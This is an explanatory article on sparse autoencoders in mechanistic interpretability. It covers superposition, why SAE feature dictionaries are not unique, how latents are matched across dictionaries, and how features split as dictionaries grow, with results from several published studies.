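# Non-uniqueness of sparse autoencoder decompositions and the counting of representational states

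## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the idea of a single list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each pattern is a candidate feature, meaning a property that the larger network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this is a DNA sequence". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained network works by breaking it into parts and finding out what each part does.

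Researchers choose the length of the dictionary, and different lengths give different lists of features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. Each layer has one dictionary with about 16,000 entries and another with about 131,000, so it is unclear how many features the layer has. The shorter list might be incomplete, the longer one might divide the same material more finely, or there might be no correct number.

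### Neurons and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Trying to assign a separate meaning to each number, or neuron, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that polysemanticity also occurs in biological brains and in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens.

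One reason a neuron can respond to several features is the choice of coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each occupy one neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the activation carries the same information. Researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons, with a single neuron as a special case.

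Training can also favour mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token correctly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of (3/4)·ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

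The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, the directions overlap, and an activation is the sum of the few directions whose features are present. The overlap causes little interference when few features are present at once. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. A simple threshold recovers any single active feature exactly, but when all three are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero.

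Older tools such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, they cannot list all the features, which is the main reason researchers turned to SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let m be the dictionary size, normally much larger than n. The first part of the SAE, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix W and adds a vector b. This gives m scores. A nonlinearity σ then sets the low scores to zero:

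f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

On any one input nearly all the entries of f(x) are zero. The second part, the decoder, holds one direction for each entry, d₁ to dₘ, and adds up the active ones in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each unit that a sparse autoencoder learns is called a latent, and it has a rule for when to fire and a decoder direction. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish the unit from the feature it is supposed to capture. In much of the earlier literature, "feature" refers to both.

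Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. Training adjusts W, b, c and the decoder directions over billions of activations so as to lower a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S grows with the activity of the latents and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without this penalty, a large SAE could copy x perfectly without explaining anything, by giving every neuron two latents, one for positive values and one for negative.

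Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, together with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative scores with zero. L1 penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. Suppose a latent has the right direction and should fire at strength a. The strength f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, so the latent fires too weakly by a fixed amount. The SAE could also lower the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its decoder directions to match. Researchers prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length 1.

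TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest scores on each input and set the rest to zero. This lets the analyst set sparsity directly, but a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. Gemma Scope uses a third type, the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has a learned threshold and the penalty depends on how many latents are active, regardless of their strength.

All these versions use a deliberately weak encoder, consisting of a matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful solver might find features that the network cannot access. The standard loss also depends only on the activation, not on what later layers do with it, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the network uses the learned features.

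The analyst chooses the SAE's dictionary size, sparsity, training data and random seed (the number that fixes its starting values), and each choice affects the list. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. They call this dependence undesirable in a method that researchers had hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. The two Gemma dictionaries differ in amount of training as well as size, because the smaller was trained on 4 billion tokens and the larger on 8 billion. Changing the seed alone also changes some of the entries.

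Dictionary size has no natural limit. Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE could, in the extreme, assign one latent to every datapoint, which would reconstruct all the data without clarifying anything about it. Many latents in a large dictionary may also never fire. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which only roughly 12 million ever did. Dictionary size therefore caps how many features an SAE can list but does not measure how many there are.

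### Vehicles, contents and canonical units

The word "feature" is ambiguous in a second way. Sometimes it means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head. Philosophers of mind call the first a vehicle and the second a content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* compares them to the lines on a map and the territory the lines stand for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the distinction to neural networks. For them, a vehicle is an internal signal or aspect of activity whose function is to carry a content, and it interacts causally with other vehicles to produce behaviour. A latent is a candidate vehicle, and the label a researcher gives it, say "Arabic script", is a guess at the content. Several vehicles might carry the same content,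 so the number of vehicles can differ from the number of contents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that mechanistic analysis could, in principle, help pick out the vehicles and clarify what they carry.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that it is natural to imagine a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones derive, though they stayed agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, turned that hope into a definition. A set of units is canonical if it is:

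- unique, so that there are no rival versions of the list;
- complete, so that the list leaves out no necessary feature;
- atomic, so that no unit on it divides into smaller ones.

If a model has canonical units, the number of features is the length of the list of those units. Some proposals for AI safety depend on such a list existing. Smith (2024), in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, discusses the strategy of checking every feature in a model for safety, which gives little assurance if the list has gaps or if its entries depend on the analyst's settings. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that the world comes divided into simple concepts. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether a network should have one feature for dogs and another for greyhounds.

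Researchers disagree about whether canonical units exist. Leask and colleagues concluded from experiments on dictionary size that SAEs do not find them, but left open whether another method could. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites that work in calling SAE features "underdetermined" as mechanisms. Williams and colleagues question whether to expect canonical units at all, since biology works well with several levels of description and no single correct one. By contrast, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain assumptions, the efficient sparse description of a network's activations is unique.

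### Colours and shapes

A small example, which Smith sketched and Leask and colleagues developed, shows how two perfect dictionaries can have different numbers of entries. Suppose a network's inputs are coloured shapes, each with exactly one of three colours (red, green, blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square, triangle). The network encodes the colour and the shape, both at strength 1, and each of the six values has its own direction, of length 1 and at right angles to the other five. The activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction, and there are nine possible activations.

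One SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. Its "blue" latent measures how far the activation extends along the blue direction, which is 1 for blue inputs and 0 for the rest. Every input activates two latents, one for its colour and one for its shape, and the activation is the sum of their directions.

Another SAE has nine latents, one for each combination. The decoder direction for the "blue square" latent is the sum of the blue and square directions. The latent's encoder adds the blue reading to the square reading and subtracts 1. The result is 1 for a blue square, 0 for an input that is blue or square but not both, and −1 for everything else, which ReLU turns into 0. Each input therefore activates only one latent, which reconstructs the activation by itself.

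| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What they stand for | single colours and shapes | colour-shape combinations |
| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, with decoder directions of length 1 | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |

The last row needs a small correction. The blue-square direction has length √2, so once the SAE scales it to length 1, the latent has to fire at √2. That is still less total activation than two latents at strength 1, so both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents are lower with the nine combinations, provided the SAE has room for them. In a TopK SAE, the result depends on the settings. With nine latents and k = 1, the combinations fit exactly and the single values can't. With six latents and k = 2, the single values fit exactly and there are too few latents for the combinations. The difference in list length grows quickly,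 and ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 latents for the single values and 100 for the combinations.

Atomicity favours six latents over nine. "Blue square" splits into blue and square, but no weighted sum of the nine combination directions gives blue alone, because each contains as much shape as colour. The nine-latent dictionary therefore could not reconstruct an activation with a colour and no shape. The example contains no such input, so it does not show that six is the real answer and nine an artefact of the penalty. The uniqueness theorems need more varied inputs than these.

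But that argument is about vectors, and vehicles also have a causal role. Suppose the later layers handled each of the nine combinations by a separate rule and never responded to colour on its own. One could then fairly argue that the network has nine vehicles, even though anyone could still read colour and shape separately from the activation. Smith puts "true" in quotation marks when describing the six atoms, and that caution seems right. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction cannot show whether the network has six vehicles or nine.

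### How many, and which ones

In the example, the nine-latent dictionary has more entries than the six-latent one, and the two have no entries in common. Either difference can occur without the other, so it helps to keep the number of features separate from their identity.

We can know how many features there are without knowing which ones they are. A commenter on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions that span it. Every pair has two directions, but the plane's geometry doesn't favor any particular pair. Sparsity is supposed to settle the choice. If many inputs contain only one of the two features, a pair lined up with the features needs a single active latent on those inputs, while most rotated pairs need two. This method fails if the features never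 occur apart, and Peng and colleagues accept that no method could then disentangle them from that data. The same problem arises when dictionaries trained from different random seeds have the same size, which the analyst sets, because they can still contain different entries.

Increasing the dictionary size can add new latents while leaving the old ones unchanged, or it can replace old latents with new ones, as in the move from six latents to nine. If every latent in the smaller dictionary reappears unchanged in the larger one, the smaller list contains no mistakes and only the total number of features is in doubt. Replacement casts doubt on the latents already found.

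Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents across all its dictionaries, and Lieberum and colleagues remark that many of them likely overlap. Counting the features therefore still requires merging duplicates, which requires a rule for when two latents are the same.

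## When two learned latents count as the same feature

Researchers need a rule for when two latents count as the same feature, both to merge duplicates and to tell whether a feature in one dictionary is also in another. The rule can't rely on a latent's position in the dictionary, because reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes. In practice, researchers measure how similar two latents are and count them as the same feature if the similarity is above some threshold.

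### Three measures of similarity

A latent's decoder direction and firing pattern (its strength on each input) determine its effect on what the network computes next. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for comparing directions and another for comparing firing patterns. As before, x is an activation, fⱼ is the strength of latent j, and dⱼ is its decoder direction, of length 1. E is the average over inputs.

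Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

dec(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is quick to compute because it requires only the dictionaries, not data.

Firing similarity compares strengths across inputs:

fire(j, k) = E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] · E[fₖ²])

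The similarity between two latents' activations is 0 if the latents never fire on the same input and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. It depends on the inputs the researcher averages over.

Effect similarity compares what happens when the researcher removes each latent's contribution. Let G be the rest of the network, from this layer to the output. Removing latent j changes the output by eⱼ = G(x − fⱼdⱼ) − G(x), and the similarity of two such changes is:

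eff(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²)

This is the most expensive of the three, because the later layers have to run again for every latent.

### How far the measures can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither decoder similarity nor firing similarity constrains the other, even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose every activation lies along one direction g, so that x = zg for some z ≥ 0. One latent fires at strength z when z is at most 2, another fires at strength z when z is above 2, and both have decoder direction g. Together they reconstruct x exactly, but their decoder similarity is 1 and their firing similarity is 0.

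For the reverse case, let x = z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Two latents both fire at strength z, one with decoder direction g₁ and the other with g₂. The reconstruction is again perfect, but now the firing similarity is 1 and the decoder similarity is 0.

The first construction is somewhat artificial because an ordinary ReLU encoder could not compute those strengths from z alone. A score that rises with z can't drop to zero at 2. The construction shows what the definitions allow, which may differ from what training produces.

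Effect similarity is related to the other two by a simple formula if each latent's contribution is small. Removing latent j then changes the output by roughly −fⱼJdⱼ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. If J is the same for every input, this linearized version of effect similarity factorizes:

eff(j, k) ≈ fire(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

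Two latents that never fire together therefore have an effect similarity of zero, whatever their directions. The formula depends on the directions only through the angle between them after the later layers have transformed them, which can be very different from the original angle that decoder similarity measures. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the later layers remove the part they share. Suvorikova and colleagues build a nearly parallel pair of this kind by adding a small perpendicular component to a common direction in one latent and subtracting it in the other. When that component is a tenth as long as the common part, the decoder similarity is 0.98, yet the effects point in opposite directions. In a real network J varies with the input, so the factorization is only an idealization.

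Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often similar latents have similar effects. Li trained SAEs from different seeds on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired their latents by decoder direction. For each pair, Li removed each latent separately and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the first combination, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder directions (the patterns that the latents respond to), but 208 of them failed. In all three combinations, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7.

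Li also gives a formula for the mismatch at the SAE's own layer, before the later layers run:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ is the firing similarity and r is the ratio of the partner's overall strength to the original's. The lowest error any r can give is 1 − (cρ)², so cρ must be at least 0.87 to keep the error at or below 0.25. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore contribute too differently to pass at this layer, even if they fire identically.

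This formula's predictions were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so the later layers seldom turn a good match into a bad one, at least in these vision models. Li found one pair for which they still did so on new images, with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output.

Decoder and firing similarity can also give very different results on the same SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues compared small dictionaries trained from different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. With a cut-off of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a counterpart by decoder similarity, compared with 29% to 31% by firing similarity. Part of this gap arises because firing strengths are never negative, so even unrelated latents score above zero. In these dictionaries, 16 of 64 latents fire on each token, so a latent fires on a quarter of tokens on average.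 Two unrelated latents that each fired at constant strength on a quarter of tokens would have a firing similarity of 0.25.

The choice of measure doesn't always matter so much. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranks several dictionary-training methods on the image-text model CLIP by their consistency across seeds, and gets the same ranking whether it matches latents by decoder direction or by firing pattern. The two measures agree less closely in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), which compares image latents with text latents in models of that kind. Pairs that fire together more tend to have closer directions, but those directions are still far from identical.

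### Pairing latents across dictionaries

A similarity score applies to two latents. Comparing two dictionaries with thousands of latents each also requires a way to choose the pairs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match latents one-to-one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. If one dictionary is a reordered copy of the other, the algorithm recovers the correct pairing. But it also pairs latents that have no good match, so a threshold is needed to exclude those pairs. Paulo and Belrose run the matching once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They call a latent shared if both runs choose the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

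Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use it in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* because it is much faster than one-to-one matching. In their data, the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the fraction of shared latents barely changed between methods.

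The threshold makes more difference. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so 0.7 is far above chance. But two directions with that cosine are still far from identical, since only about half of one's squared length lies along the other. Gerasimov and colleagues, who took the value from Leask and colleagues, tried a range of thresholds on several types of SAE. Raising the threshold always reduced the fraction of latents that recur in nearly every run and increased the fraction that recur in almost none, but it didn't change the order of the SAE types. A threshold of 0.7 therefore seems adequate for deciding which type is more reproducible, but the number of matches depends on the threshold chosen.

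Optimal transport can match a latent partly to each of several latents in the other dictionary, so it produces a set of fractions instead of a list of matches. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared strength, E[fⱼ²]. The method then moves the weight of one dictionary onto the other with the smallest possible total penalty. The penalty for moving one unit of weight from latent j to latent k is 2(1 − fire(j, k)), which ranges from 0 for identical firing patterns to 2 for latents that never fire together.

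In one TinyStories-1M comparison, two latents both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's total. The degree to which they count as the same feature can therefore depend on which latent's total is used.

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with at least five seeds for each dictionary size. For TinyStories-1M, the average cost between seeds was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families. The difference is small but well outside sampling error (95% interval 0.023 to 0.030). Both measurements used the same trained dictionaries, so how well two dictionaries agree can depend on the text. The difference did not hold in the larger models, where it ranged from −2.3% to +2.1% and was consistent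 with zero in tests with ten seeds.

In the three larger models, weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between seeds. Between 2 and 16 latents per dictionary held about half of the energy, often firing on punctuation and common function words, but they accounted for only 16% to 29% of the disagreement. The weakest latents, with about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. A score weighted by energy therefore depends heavily on a few latents and is a poor substitute for a count.

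The method also has a smoothing setting that spreads each latent's weight over more partners. Suvorikova and colleagues compared a Pythia dictionary with itself under the setting they used for the larger models, and only 28% to 29% of the weight stayed on the right latents, compared with 77% to 81% for GPT-2. The fractions for individual Pythia latents are therefore not very reliable.

### One latent that becomes several

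Suppose a latent in one dictionary fires at strength z, and another dictionary divides its job among several latents. Each of these fires at strength z on its own portion of the inputs and is silent elsewhere, and all of them keep the original direction. If one part has energy m₁ and the original has energy m, then E[fⱼfₖ] is m₁, because the two latents fire equally on that portion and the part is silent on the rest. The firing similarity is

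m₁ / √(m · m₁) = √(m₁/m)

which is the square root of the part's share of the energy. If the latent splits evenly in two, each half has a firing similarity of 0.71 with the original, just enough to match at 0.7. If it splits evenly in three, the similarity is 0.58 and no part matches. With a 60/40 split, the larger part matches (0.77) and the smaller does not (0.63).

Decoder similarity is 1 in all these cases, so if features are identified by direction, every part is the same feature as the original and the larger dictionary contains nothing new. If features are identified by firing pattern, a split into three replaces one feature with three new ones. The linearized effect similarity matches the firing-pattern similarity here, because identical directions make the second factor in the formula 1. One-to-one matching pairs the original with one of the parts and the other parts with unrelated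 latents.

To test whether splits of this kind explained the failures, Li replaced the single partner with up to eight latents, or with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In the setting where 1,790 of 2,560 pairs had passed with a single partner, 1,795 passed with up to eight latents and 1,852 with the weighted sum. Clean splits were evidently not the main cause of failure here. However, both SAEs were the same size, and splitting is mainly a difference between small and large dictionaries.

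### Why matches do not add up to a count

If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. This transitivity lets us sort things into groups and count the groups. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive.

Suppose three decoder directions lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and two latents match if their cosine is at least 0.7. The direction at 40 degrees matches both of the others, with a cosine of 0.77 to each, but the outer two have a cosine of 0.17 and do not match each other. The three therefore cannot be sorted into groups so that two latents share a group exactly when they match.

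Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a pool of latents from many SAEs. They went through the pool in order and kept each latent unless its cosine with one they had already kept was at least 0.7. Applied to the three directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, this procedure keeps one latent if it starts at 40 degrees, because both neighbours count as duplicates. If it starts at 0 degrees, it keeps two, the latents at 0 and 80 degrees. This dependence on order mattered little to them because they wanted good starting values for new SAEs, not a count of features.

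The coloured shapes from the previous section give a more striking example if we pool the six latents for single colours and shapes with the nine for combinations. "Blue" and "square" each have a cosine of 0.71 with "blue square", while any two combinations have a cosine of at most 0.5. The procedure discards all the combinations and keeps six latents if it starts with the single values, but discards all the single values and keeps nine if it starts with the combinations. With a threshold of 0.75, it keeps all fifteen.

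Comparing latents by their firing patterns or their effects has the same problem, because these similarities are also cosines. Two latents can each match a third without matching each other. For example, when a latent splits evenly into two that never fire together, its firing pattern matches both of theirs, but their similarity to each other is 0.

One could sort latents into groups by putting any two connected by a chain of matches in the same group. But nine directions spaced 40 degrees apart around a circle would then all count as one feature, although some of them are nearly opposite. Requiring a similarity of exactly 1 would make matching transitive, but latents from separate training runs would then practically never match.

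Once the measure, matching method and threshold are fixed, the fraction of latents in one dictionary that have a counterpart in another is well defined, because calculating it does not require sorting latents into groups. Counting the distinct features in the two dictionaries together also requires the analyst to pick an order or a grouping rule, because thresholded similarity is not what philosophers would call an identity condition.

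### Are borderline cases rare?

One reply is that this matters only if many cases are borderline. If actual pairs of latents are either nearly identical or clearly different, a threshold between the two groups would sort them correctly.

If two latents each lie within a certain angle of a third, they lie within twice that angle of each other. Matching by a cosine threshold is therefore transitive if every pair of latents has a cosine of at least c or below 2c² − 1, and the threshold lies between those two values. For c = 0.9, no pair may have a cosine between 0.62 and 0.9. If matches can have cosines as low as 0.7, no pair may have a cosine between −0.02 and 0.7.

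The best evidence for a gap comes from Paulo and Belrose. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M and plotted the similarities of the matched pairs. The plot has two peaks, one for close matches and one for latents whose partners are mostly unrelated. But some pairs fall between the peaks. One of their example pairs has a similarity of 0.75, and according to automatic descriptions, both latents respond to percent signs. The plot also shows only each latent's similarity to its assigned partner, whereas removing duplicates from a pool depends on the similarities of all pairs.

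Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent had a match in the other runs. About 10% of latents recurred in at most 5% of runs and 52% in at least 95%, which leaves 38% in between, although they describe relatively few latents as lying in the middle. Across 27 combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, the share in between ranged from 22% to 53%. These rates are only indirect evidence about similarity, since a latent could have an excellent match in half of the runs and none in the rest. A latent with a cosine of 0.72 in every run would also count as perfectly stable, even though each match is borderline.

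In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found many more intermediate cases. They compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 66.6% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, but only 2.2% also had both cosine similarities above 0.7. The average decoder similarity was 0.45.

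These latents may have been easy to pair because the runs started from the same random values. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print suggest this, since the paired latents have the same position in both dictionaries. Latents with a recognisable partner also did not always match it in content. In one pair with moderate similarity, the automatic description of one latent was about medical topics, while the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

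Some of the borderline cases probably result from too little training. With 50 million tokens, the fraction of shared latents rose from 2.2% to 28.9%. Even then, another 55% of latents had a partner that both matchings agreed on but that fell short of the threshold.

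## Feature splitting as the dictionary grows

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, they usually get more latents that fire. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one latent from the smaller dictionary, each firing on some of the inputs that activated the original. For example, separate latents for commas and question marks might replace a single latent for punctuation.

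The list can also grow because the larger dictionary has a latent for something the smaller one missed altogether, or through composition, where one latent stands for two properties occurring together, like the "blue square" latent in the colours-and-shapes example. Some of the extra latents may also be duplicates that respond to the same inputs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found that more than half of his latents fired very rarely and had almost the same encoder direction. Their decoder directions differed, so whether they count as duplicates depends on which direction is compared.

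The count should include new features but not duplicates. It is harder to decide how to count the results of splitting and composition, because it is unclear whether the broad latents or the narrow ones are the real features. Splitting and composition are also hard to tell apart, since a "blue square" latent combines two features but could equally be described as a split of "blue" or of "square". *Tree SAE* (2026) distinguishes them by what the latents represent. A comma is a kind of punctuation mark, so a comma latent is a split of a broader punctuation latent, whereas a "red triangle" latent is a composition because red and triangular are independent properties.

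### From base64 to San Francisco

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less support to another digit. This is probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found ordinary text. At least the split between letters and digits matches a difference in what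 the model should predict, which is some evidence that the model itself distinguishes the two.

Larger dictionaries also had separate latents for "the" in different technical subjects. One latent made words such as "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely to come next, and another did the same for "gauge" and "Lagrangian". The splits did not form a tree, because latents also merged from one dictionary size to the next.

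Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features. Many of these features would lie in tight clusters, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with a single, more general latent. If so, a small dictionary is a usable summary of the features, and finding their exact number matters less than it seems. But they also wrote that, under some other theories of how networks store features, the question of the correct number may not be well posed.

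In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had new features nearby, a group of latents about earthquakes, whereas none of the closest latents in the smallest dictionary were related to earthquakes.

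Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals, and found that a concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether it had a latent. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion such latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

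This makes it hard to say when a list is complete, because there is always a rarer concept. But a dictionary can represent a concept without giving it its own latent. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the network also represents the city that way, a complete list of the network's features should not have a separate entry for the city. They did not estimate the total number of features, but thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of it, and wondered whether finding "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

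### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a method to separate new information from finer versions of old information. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. They then added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one without retraining and measured the reconstruction error.

If the smaller SAE already reconstructs a component zg of the activation, adding a latent that also contributes zg makes the output contain 2zg and raises the squared error on that component from zero to z². If the smaller SAE misses the component, adding the same latent removes the error. So an added latent that lowers the error represents something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises it mostly duplicates what the smaller SAE already reconstructed.

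Latents from the larger SAE tended to lower the error if their highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and to raise it if that similarity was above 0.7. Leask and colleagues therefore used 0.7 as the boundary, calling latents below it novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. They swapped reconstruction latents in groups, replacing similar latents in the smaller SAE with those from the larger one.

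When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had low similarity to every latent in the smaller one. One of these novel latents fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had similarities of about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Different random seeds are unlikely to explain so many novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents were above the similarity threshold.

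The full error fell from 2.72 to 2.22 between these two sizes, and the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. The paper describes the swaps inconsistently, in one place as improving reconstruction on average and in another as generally increasing the error while reducing the number of active latents. But because the process ended at the larger SAE's error, the swaps must have lowered the error overall and produced the rest of the improvement. Finer latents therefore seem to add some accuracy as well as sparsity.

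The cosine threshold that separates novel latents from reconstruction latents varies between SAEs. For two SAEs from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, the same test put it at 0.4 instead of 0.7. The threshold can also misclassify a latent that only combines old ones. A latent whose direction is an equal mixture of n perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them. This is 0.71 for two directions, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent, but 0.58 for three. An equal mixture of three perpendicular old latents would therefore count as novel under the 0.7 rule, even though its direction contains nothing new. Measuring its effect on the error would reveal this, because adding it would count the same material twice.

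### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. Each latent in the meta-SAE, called a meta-latent, is a direction that many of the original decoder directions share.

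A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, has 2,304 meta-latents and uses about four of them to represent each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports, Ireland, and words beginning with R. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

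The paper says that latents "often" decompose, but doesn't give the share that do. Its main figure is the share of variance in the decoder directions that the meta-SAE explains, 55.47%. That average could come from partly decomposing all the latents or from decomposing some well and others badly, so it doesn't mean that 55% of latents are composite. It does show that the directions share a lot of structure. By a rough calculation, in the 768 dimensions GPT-2 small has at this layer, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction's squared length.

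The decompositions also help identify the original latents. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test was slightly too easy, because each meta-latent's description was based on all the latents whose decompositions included it, including the one to be identified. This probably helped only a little, since with these settings each meta-latent appears in the decompositions of about 85 latents on average.

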